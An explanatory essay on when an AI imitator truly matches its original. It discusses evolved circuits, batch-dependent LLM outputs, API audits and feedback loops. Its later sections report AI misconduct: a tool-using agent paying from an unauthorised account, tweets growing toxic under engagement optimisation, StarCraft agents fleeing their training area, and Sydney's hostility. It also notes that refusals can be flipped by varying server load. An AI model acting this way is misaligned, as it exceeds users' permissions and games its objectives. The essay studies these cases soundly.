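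Developers could keep the tree and run it again whenever an answer matters. If the imitator is query-equivalent to the tree, a mistake that inspectors find in the tree's working is a good reason to distrust the imitator's answer to the same question. Rerunning the tree gives inspectors an argument for or against the answer, but no information about how the imitator reached it, so it can't replace informed oversight. Each check also requires another full run of the tree, which limits how many answers anyone will check.

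### A lower price and a larger total

Thinking tokens cost money even if nobody reads them. AI companies sell effort as a setting (Wei et al., 2026, *Exstill*), and OpenAI bills thinking tokens at the output rate. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that thinking tokens make up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running a reasoning model. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tests models with reasoning on and off, and finds that reasoning multiplied one model's tokens by 21 and made some models more than ten times slower. An imitator that gives the same answers without the thinking could therefore be much cheaper to run.

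The distilled model would also use less electricity than the original, even if their answers matched. Google engineers reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a ten-watt bulb for about a minute and a half. The figure depends on which equipment is counted, and was 0.10 watt-hours when they included only the active AI chips and left out idle machines, other hardware and cooling. The median is also a poor guide to the energy used by the most demanding prompts, for which a model may write thousands of tokens.

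Counting tokens can exaggerate how much computation distillation saves. Branch-Solve-Merge generates about 530 times as many tokens as the distilled judge, but Yu and colleagues estimate that it takes only five to six times as much computation as an ordinary automated evaluation. One likely reason is that any judge also uses computation to process the question and both replies.

Prices have fallen for many other reasons, including better chips and better training. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, dropping 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The rate depends heavily on the test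 and the score, and earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. The electricity used per answer may not have fallen at the same rate as the price.

Suppose the original system costs 13 cents per answer and an equivalent imitator costs one cent. A company that asks 1,000 questions a day would cut its daily bill from $130 to $10 by switching. But at the lower price, the company might also start using the imitator to check every email and every line of a log file. At 13,000 questions a day it would be spending $130 again, and at 50,000 it would spend $500. Likewise, if the imitator uses a thirteenth of the energy per answer, total energy use rises once people ask more than 13 times as many questions.

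Spending on AI has grown while the price of a given score has fallen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is a yearly rate of almost $40 billion, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Total spending can therefore rise steeply even when each answer becomes much cheaper, though these figures don't isolate the effect of price, because the total presumably includes training, and customers were buying more capable models as well as cheaper ones.

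The transcript result doesn't rule this out, because it compares runs of the same length, and users may ask more questions when each one is cheap. Price can also change which questions they ask, as the delay did in the password check.

An imitator that gives the same answers as the original can have a larger total effect because it is used more. Suppose both systems give dangerous security advice once in every 100,000 queries. At 100 queries a day, the original would do so about once every three years. If a low price brings the imitator a million queries a day, it would do so about ten times a day. Developers could keep the totals equal by capping the imitator's queries, but they would then lose much of the benefit of a cheaper imitator.

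## Evolved circuits that depended on their surroundings

Lookup tables, compiled programs and distilled models differ from their originals mostly in their outputs besides the answer, such as a delay or heat from the processor. The transcript result also requires the query to be the only input. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that broke this condition, even though the artificial evolution that produced it scored designs only on their answers. In artificial evolution, a program generates random designs, scores them, and breeds new designs from the highest scorers.

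### Two tones and no clock

Thompson worked with a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can rewire by writing to its memory. He used a 10-by-10 corner of its 64-by-64 grid of cells. Each cell can take signals from its four neighbours, combine them with a simple logical operation such as AND, and pass the result on. A string of 1,800 bits determines what the 100 cells do and how they connect, so there are more than 10⁵⁴¹ possible settings.

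The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A designer would normally count the ticks of a clock during each cycle of the input, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to get through a cell, so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by under 500 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the higher tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

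The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. If V₁ and V₁₀ are the average output voltages during the two tones, the score was essentially

|V₁ − V₁₀|.

The highest-scoring string went into the next generation unchanged. The program bred the other 49 from parents with good scores, usually by joining part of one string to part of another, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each. The score did not measure how a circuit worked.

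The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that just passed its input through received a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson had to multiply the two voltage readings by constants that differed by less than 1% to remove this reward.

In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 2,800, the best circuit separated the tones, apart from some rapid glitches, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on five-second tests. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts, with no delay that Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

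A digital designer would have found some of the intermediate outputs absurd. The transistors in a logic gate amplify so strongly that the gate's output normally settles at one of two voltages, which stand for 0 and 1. Designers follow rules that give gates time to settle, but the search did not enforce them. The chip was built for digital logic, yet Thompson describes the evolved circuit as an analogue system whose voltages vary continuously.

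### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. A program then held cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and left each one fixed if the score didn't fall. Some cells had too small an effect for the program to detect, so he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. By his count, the circuit used 32 cells.

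Thompson couldn't hold some cells at a constant value without harming the circuit, even though they had no path to the output. Fixing one of these cells in the top-left corner only added stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed, but fixing one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, although none of its neighbours used the result of its logical operation. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one wire disturbs another nearby.

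How the circuit measures time is also uncertain. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attribute it to a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is the unintended ability of wiring to store a small amount of charge. Random changes to the bits sometimes produced a useful interaction, and the program kept the strings that scored well. Nobody had listed such effects as resources, and the circuit had no goal of finding them.

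### The same bits in another place

According to the chip's wiring diagram, the same 1,800 bits should produce the same circuit in any 10-by-10 region. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit's score fell too.

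Temperature also changed the answers. At 31.2 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz. Between those limits, it switched rapidly between the two voltages. Heating or cooling the chip moved the limits, and if they moved far enough, one of the two test tones fell between them. When a 60-watt light bulb warmed the chip to 43.0 °C, the output for the high tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. Thompson then cooled the chip to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening, and the output for the low tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts.

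He didn't find this surprising. The circuit's only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, which depends on temperature. During evolution the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and over that range the circuit worked perfectly.

Suppose an ordinary tone detector, with a clock and a counter, is the original and the evolved circuit is its imitator. The tone is the query and the voltage is the answer. Someone who compared the two at 31 °C, using the two test tones, would find that they always agreed. Write s for the surroundings. The comparison has then established that

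O(a | h, q, s) = I(a | h, q, s)

for those queries and for values of s near 31 °C. It says nothing about 43 °C, where the equation is false. Repeating the test at the same temperature, however many times, would not reveal this.

As a remedy, Thompson proposed varying the conditions during evolution. He would load each candidate circuit onto about ten chips from different batches, hold the chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score the circuit on all of them. He was hopeful that this would work but not certain, because no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

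Moving a circuit to another chip can disrupt it much more than moving it within the same chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on a modern chip without using its clock. They then loaded the same file onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled.

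Part of this sensitivity comes from working without a clock, whether the circuit is evolved or designed by hand. Whitley and colleagues also made an unclocked oscillator by hand, and on four chips in the same conditions it ran at between 9.365 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%, though it did work on every chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful repeat of the tone experiment on current hardware, so the result was not limited to the discontinued product first used.

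### An oscillator that was really a radio

In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported a case in which the missing input came from outside the circuit. Layzell had set out to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, which stores charge, but he provided none. A board of programmable switches connected the transistors, and the program tested each arrangement on the real board.

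Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell rewarded any output at all to get the search started. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, and k a constant. The fraction f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, so it rewards a steady signal. But the samples were only 100 microseconds apart, which means that a signal had to stay steady for just two thousandths of a second.

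Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their outputs were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and the signals were stable enough over the sampling period to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and one end led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuit very sensitive. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and fell if that person touched electrical ground.

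Some of the real oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby workbench was unplugged. Reloading such a circuit made it work again whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave current the path to 0 volts that they needed. This is a problem for anyone testing an imitator, since the test equipment helped produce the right answers. A circuit that passed the test would have stopped working once the oscilloscope was removed.

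*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the radio in a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning, and concludes that a system that can achieve its goal by reaching outside its intended limits will do so. That is too strong for this experiment, in which half the runs produced real oscillators. It also describes the circuit as if it had a goal, when the only goal was in the scoring program. The results support the narrower claim that selecting circuits by their output may keep any physical effect that improves the output, including effects the designers never considered.

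The radio is also poor evidence that selection would produce a transmitter like the one in Yudkowsky's puzzle solver. Receiving a signal improved the circuit's score directly, whereas sending one would have helped only if it changed the circuit's own output during the test, which lasted a few thousandths of a second. The oscilloscope case is closer to a transmitter, since current left the circuit and flowed through another device, but selection favoured that current only for its effect on the circuit's output.

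### What a clock prevents

Ordinary digital chips suppress the effects that these circuits depended on. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, list four properties that designers usually try to enforce:

- Parts that aren't meant to store information respond only to their present inputs.
- Signals travel in one direction.
- The same inputs and starting conditions always give the same outputs.
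- A central clock keeps signals in different parts of the chip in step.

The clock gives each group of gates time to settle before the next group uses the result. If the gates need 4 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 5, the chip still gives the same answer when heat slows the gates to 4.3 nanoseconds. The four properties hold only approximately, because real components have noise, feedback and some memory of past signals. Enforcing them more strictly takes more time or energy.

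Neural-network training normally takes place in software above this layer. It uses equations to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Those equations don't include voltages or interactions between neighbouring wires, so training can't strengthen a helpful interaction. Bird and Layzell make a similar point about simulated evolution, where the programmer must specify in advance what can affect a sensor. A set of weights is therefore much easier to move between machines than an evolved circuit, although a model's answers can still vary with the load on the server.

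Software also has unlisted effects. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Jakob Foerster of training agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The agents' rewards rose because they had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently. The researchers, who had thought the agents were learning to fight, changed the program so that leaving the area no longer worked. A clocked processor does not prevent this kind of effect, because the processor carried out every instruction correctly.

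One premise of Cohen and Hutter's argument is that a computation is unlikely to have visible outside effects by accident. The evolved circuits are only weak evidence against this, because they ran without the usual safeguards and their training rewarded physical effects that changed the output. The PCs in Layzell's laboratory are better evidence. They were ordinary digital computers that nobody had selected for transmitting, but their radio signals were strong enough for ten transistors and some copper tracks to pick up. Digital design does much less to stop a computer from disturbing its surroundings than to stop small physical disturbances from changing its answers.

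The premise is therefore reasonable if it means only that ordinary training won't build an imitator around unlisted physical effects. Even a correctly working computer has such effects.

Even the reasonable version depends on how developers train and run their models. If they reward a model for low power use measured on the actual machine, physical effects influence its score again. Hardware may also change. Aifer and colleagues propose saving energy with chips that relax some of the four properties, for example by running the clock too fast for reliable results or lowering the supply voltage. They suggest neural networks as one use. An imitator trained on such a chip could match its original perfectly on that chip but give different answers on another chip from the same factory.

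## A language model whose answer depends on other users' requests

Thompson's circuit gave different answers when the room got warmer. Clocked chips resist that kind of disturbance, but commercial language models running on them often still give different answers to the same question, even with random sampling switched off. The answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software normally picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score. In theory, the model at temperature 0 is therefore a fixed function from prompts to answers.

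### Sums that depend on the size of the batch

Graphics processors (GPUs) are most efficient when they do the same work on a lot of data, so a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The server can admit new requests and drop finished ones after every token (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CoRun*). The batch size can therefore change many times during one answer.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With only one request, the program splits the sum between two GPU cores to keep both busy. One core calculates a + b, the other calculates c + d, and the program adds the two results. With four requests, there is enough work for both cores without splitting sums, so each core takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right.

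In exact arithmetic the order makes no difference. But models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits, and the four numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4.

- In a batch of one, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and 4 + 4 is 8. Then 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.
- In a batch of four, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000. Adding 4 again gives 1000, and so does adding the last 4.

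The exact sum is 1012. Real GPUs work in binary and keep more digits, but they round in the same way, and a large model does billions of additions for every token. The resulting differences in the scores are usually too small to matter, but if two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so everything after it can change too.

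In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a language model server produces exactly the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests. They rejected the common explanation that outputs vary because of a race between the GPU's cores, in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. A language model normally uses no operation whose result depends on such a race, and repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits every time.

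If the query were the whole batch, the server would be a fixed function of its query. But each user sends only one of the requests in the batch, so a comparison that records one user's messages leaves out the other users' messages, which also affect the answer.

Usually the number and length of the other requests matter, but their content does not. Mixture-of-experts models may be an exception. These models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that when the sub-networks have limited capacity, which ones process a token can depend on the other texts the server is handling.

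### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have later split into at least 72 versions.

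In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a smaller model and 350 requests. They ran each request alone, then ran them all again on a server receiving six requests a second. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then for almost none before the second. Some of the later mismatch may come from misalignment, since one extra word shifts every token after it.

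Different wording doesn't always mean a different answer. Both statements about Feynman's birthplace, for example, are true. School maths problems give a clearer measure because each has a single right answer. In a test reported in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changing only the server load changed the model's answer to 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems (2.5%).

### What a fixed answer costs

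The remedy in the Feynman experiment was to make the kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, batch-invariant. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Making the software batch-invariant slowed it down. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after Thinking Machines Lab improved one kernel, without much effort to optimise the rest. Within two weeks, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, had built on the method, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

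Making one user's answer reproducible can slow down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. They propose generating tokens the fast way and then recalculating the recent ones in blocks of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server discards it and everything after it, and continues from the last match. More than half of their requests needed no correction.

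Zhao and colleagues also keep the fast kernels, but give them batches of a constant size. Their server processes each prompt by itself, then generates tokens in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. This produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels did. The method is inefficient when the server is nearly idle, because almost all the computation then goes into dummy entries.

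Xin and colleagues found that making every kernel batch-invariant, the original remedy, leaves a gap, because the serving software chooses between kernels according to batch size, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. Before the server starts, their version fixes whatever those choices depend on. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, also describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead, in both training and use, so letting answers vary with the load in late 2026 is mostly the operator's choice.

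### Which answer is the original's

Even if a server's answers don't depend on the batch, they still depend on the hardware, the software, the number format and how the model is divided between GPUs. The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues prove holds only when all of these stay the same. Their proof is an induction over tokens, much like the proof of the transcript result.

Changing the hardware can change a model's results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) compares a model's internal values on seven types of GPU. The values were identical across repeated runs on the same type, and also between Nvidia's H100 and H200, which share a design for the relevant circuits. GPUs of different designs produced different values. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), a model answered whether England lost a game in the 1966 World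 Cup. Its scores for "yes" and "no" differed between three combinations of hardware and software, and in one of them the answer changed.

So at temperature 0, a model may not be query-equivalent to itself on another GPU. Anyone who wants to compare an imitator with "the original's answer" has to specify the load, hardware and numerical precision under which the original gave it. The alternative is to average over them. If w(s) is the share of queries that arrive when the surroundings are s, the averaged original is

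O(a | h, q) = Σₛ w(s) × O(a | h, q, s).

Matching the original's answers on average across loads is easier to test than matching them at each load, because auditors can send queries at random times and pool the answers. But it is a weaker guarantee. Suppose the original always recommends shutting down a particular machine when the load from other users is light and never does when it is heavy, and half of all queries arrive at each. An imitator that decides by a separate coin flip for each query matches the average on a first query. Someone who asks only at night, when the load is light, gets the shutdown recommendation every time from the original but only half the time from the imitator.

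The transcript result assumes that the next query depends only on the history. A user whose query times are correlated with the server's load, for example because they work at night, breaks that assumption even if they know nothing about the server. An averaged comparison is therefore valid only for users whose queries arrive under the same mix of conditions as the test queries.

### Auditing a model through its answers

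Many companies sell access to models that someone else developed, and their customers see only the answers. A company can save money by quantising the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, or by substituting a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how customers can check for such changes. The customer collects answers from the company and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

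The test scores two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Let S(P, P) be the average score for two answers from the trusted copy, S(Q, Q) for two from the company, and S(P, Q) for one of each. The test statistic estimates

S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q),

which is 0 if the distributions are the same. For example, if the trusted copy always answers "yes" and the company's model answers "yes" or "no" equally often, the result is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Real samples give a value slightly off 0 even when nothing has changed. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues calculated the statistic 1,000 times with both samples from the trusted copy, and counted a result as a detection only if it would arise by chance at most 5% of the time.

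They used 25 prompts, ten answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer. With those 250 answers from each side, the median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
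| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged Gemma-2 with 8-bit weights no more often than it raised false alarms, and it was also poor at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected replacement with a different model 100% of the time, except between closely related Llama models.

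In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, using a stricter 1% threshold, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's released weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) made repeated checks much cheaper by looking for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They send short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep any that produce more than one answer. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that one token appears every time. The answers to these prompts vary partly because of rounding and varying batches, so the audit uses the same instability that produced the 80 answers about Feynman.

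Using five prompts, each sampled three times per check, their method scored 0.9 on a standard measure of detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the same cost, the best earlier method that used only answers, a version of the test by Gao and colleagues, scored 0.61. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in eight of 53 commercial services. One company's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. A different GPU or compiler can also break a tie, so an alarm doesn't always mean the model has changed.

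A dishonest company could use the cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports detecting this better than earlier tests did. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method that also estimates the fraction of requests sent to the other model.

All these audits test query equivalence, so they share its limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers and cautions that a pass doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. The test can even miss a difference on those prompts. If one system answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, the token frequencies at each position are the same, so the statistic is 0. Other ways of scoring the answers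 would detect the difference, but they generally need more samples.

No number of samples would reveal a change that doesn't affect the distribution of answers. A company could keep a copy of every prompt, move the model to another country or double its electricity use, and still pass every audit based on sampled answers.

### Is the variation harmless?

Language models are random by design, and there is good evidence that a little more randomness from the server is unimportant. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) repeats a set of experiments on a second type of GPU with the same batch-invariant server. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, but accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, and all nine conclusions that were checked stayed the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether, though it accepts that the effects of this variation are not purely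 cosmetic.

Temperature 0 also exaggerates the problem. If two tokens are tied, a rounding difference of 0.01 in one score decides the choice. At temperature 1, the same difference raises that token's probability only from 50% to about 50.25%. Users who sample at ordinary temperatures would hardly notice the effect.

Refusals are a harder test because one changed token near the start can turn a refusal into compliance with a dangerous request. Kadadekar (2026) looked for such changes in small models at temperature 0 in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. An automatic scorer flagged 63 candidates, but a human reader found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a separate run on 55 suspicious prompts, changing the batch changed 22 labels with standard kernels and none with batch-invariant ones.

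The direction of the flips isn't settled. Across 15 models, 159 answers flipped from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. When Kadadekar instead varied which other requests were in the batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards the unsafe answer. That experiment found no overall effect, but it could only have detected an effect of at least 4.7 percentage points.

A rate of 0.16% is reassuring if the flips are scattered at random, but less so if someone can choose the conditions. A person who wants a forbidden answer could repeat a borderline request at different times of day, or send a burst of other requests to change the batch. Kadadekar studied ordinary changes in serving, not deliberate ones like these. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) finds that floating-point errors are small but correlated, so they may not cancel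 out over many calculations, and copies of a model under the same load could err together.

Small differences can also accumulate in training. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates a model's answers and another recalculates their probabilities to adjust the weights. Thinking Machines Lab found that rounding differences between the two programs made the model's rewards collapse partway through training unless the researchers applied a statistical correction. When the programs' results matched to the last bit, training ran smoothly without the correction. Xin and colleagues likewise saw a run collapse with standard software, while a run with their own software stayed stable.

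Dependence on the batch can also hide large errors. According to InfoQ (2025), a compiler error was one of three faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It made a shortcut for finding the highest-scoring tokens sometimes return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic said at the time that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even if the company never chooses to do so, load can still determine whether a user encounters a bug. Developers who tested an imitator one question at a time, on an otherwise idle server, could miss such a fault however many questions they asked.

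## A language model whose outputs change its next inputs

In the Feynman experiment, the model's answers did not affect later requests. Outside the laboratory, a model's output often influences its next input. If it posts a message, it receives people's reactions, and if it tries to pay a bill, the bank's software returns a confirmation or an error. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) call this a feedback loop in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* and measure what happens when a model repeats the loop several times.

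Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which could search Twitter and read the results, is a real example. A user extracted its hidden instructions and tweeted them. In a later conversation with the same user, Sydney found the tweet and its replies became hostile. Pan's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), describes this case and gives the experiments in full.

Let w₀, w₁, …, wₙ be the states of the world during a run, R(w) a measure of the goal the user set, and S(w) a measure of some harm the user didn't mention. Pan says that a run exhibits in-context reward hacking if

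R(w₀) < R(wₙ) and S(w₀) < S(wₙ).

The hacking is "in-context" because it happens after training, when the model's weights are fixed and only its input text changes. The definition compares the start of a run with its end, so meeting it doesn't by itself show that pursuing the goal caused the harm.

### Eleven rounds of tweets

In the main experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 topics taken from popular news headlines, in the style of one of four American news organisations. After its first attempt, it had to write a more engaging tweet than the last one. GPT-3.5 stood in for the public by choosing between the old tweet and the new one, and the winner became the starting point for the next round. This went on for 11 rounds. The Perspective API, a widely used classifier, scored each tweet's toxicity.

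Engagement and toxicity both rose. One run began with a sober tweet about a crowd disaster in Seoul that had killed at least 146 people. By the eighth round the tweet called it a massacre and demanded change, and by the eleventh it blamed "FAULTY leadership" and warned readers that their own city could be next. Average toxicity stayed roughly between 0.04 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the typical tweet was still far from abusive.

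The arrangement resembles Thompson's artificial evolution, with GPT-4 generating variants and GPT-3.5 selecting among them. The selection step did not penalise toxicity, just as Thompson's scoring did not penalise dependence on temperature.

Pan tried two remedies. Telling GPT-4 that the tweets must not be toxic made the increase in toxicity smaller but didn't remove it. Using a larger model increased toxicity. Of three Claude 3 models, the larger ones wrote tweets that were more engaging but also more toxic. Pan suggests that larger models follow instructions better and so exploit an incomplete instruction more fully, though three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

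Hiding a model's earlier tweets from it wouldn't necessarily help either. Toxicity also rose in another version, where four competing agents each had to improve on the most engaging tweet any of them had written in the previous round.

### A payment that fails twice

A loop can also change what a model with tools does. ToolEmu is a set of 144 tasks in which an agent must carry out a user's request by calling software that GPT-4 simulates. Pan made the simulated software return between zero and three errors per task, since real services sometimes fail.

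In one task, the agent had to send John $332. It tried to pay from one account, but the software reported that the balance was too low. It tried to add $1,000 to that account, but the software rejected the bank details. It then listed the user's linked accounts, found another with money in it, and paid John from that one, which the user had never authorised it to use.

For runs with three errors, GPT-4 rated the worst violation of the user's constraints in each stretch between errors, from 0 (none) to 3 (most severe). The average ratings ranged from roughly 0.2 to 1.6 and tended to rise after each error. In a separate test, each call had a 10%, 40% or 70% chance of failing, and GPT-3.5 committed more violations as failures became more common.

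The evidence that agents also became more helpful needs care because Pan plots cumulative helpfulness, adding the scores from tasks with one error to those from tasks with none, and so on. No score can be negative, so the curve couldn't have fallen even if agents did worse on tasks with more errors. The curve does show that agents achieved something on tasks with errors, which supports the narrower claim that they can recover.

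A test with one fixed question per task would have missed most of this. The agent first responded to the request to pay John with an ordinary attempt to pay him, and the violation came only after the second error. In the tweet experiment, the rise in toxicity was statistically detectable only after several rounds. Pan therefore recommends that developers test with more rounds, more kinds of loop and more unusual inputs. Microsoft responded to Sydney by limiting the length of conversations, which prevents some late failures but doesn't reveal what they would have been.

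These experiments were simulations in which one language model represented the public and another the bank, and the models are now old. Another study supports the general pattern. McKee-Reid et al. (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, let a model reflect on its earlier attempts at a task and found that reflection could lead it to rare ways of gaming the rules that might not appear on a first attempt.

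### Which histories a test has covered

These experiments show that a model can behave acceptably on a first query and worse after a history that its own outputs helped to create. Two systems whose first tweets are equally mild could therefore write very different tweets by the eleventh. The experiments didn't include an imitator, so they can't show that one behaves differently from the system it imitates.

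Query equivalence rules this out because it covers every history, including those in which the model's outputs change its next inputs. By the transcript result, if the platform and the bank respond only to what the model sends them, an equivalent imitator of GPT-4 would turn toxic exactly as often as GPT-4 does.

Single questions test only the case where the history is empty, so a developer who checks 100 headlines this way has checked only the first step for each. In the tweet experiment, each comparison had two possible results, so ten comparisons can produce 1,024 different sequences of results for a single headline, before counting the different tweets GPT-4 might have written.

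Comparing only first responses can be misleading, because a model that matches people at first may diverge from them later. In a public-goods game, each player decides in every round how much money to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. People usually start out fairly generous and give less as the game goes on. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares 11 language models with people in this game. Eight models gave amounts within a preset margin of the human figure in the first round, but none did in the final round. Seven models ended up giving more than they had at the start, three gave the same, and one gave less.

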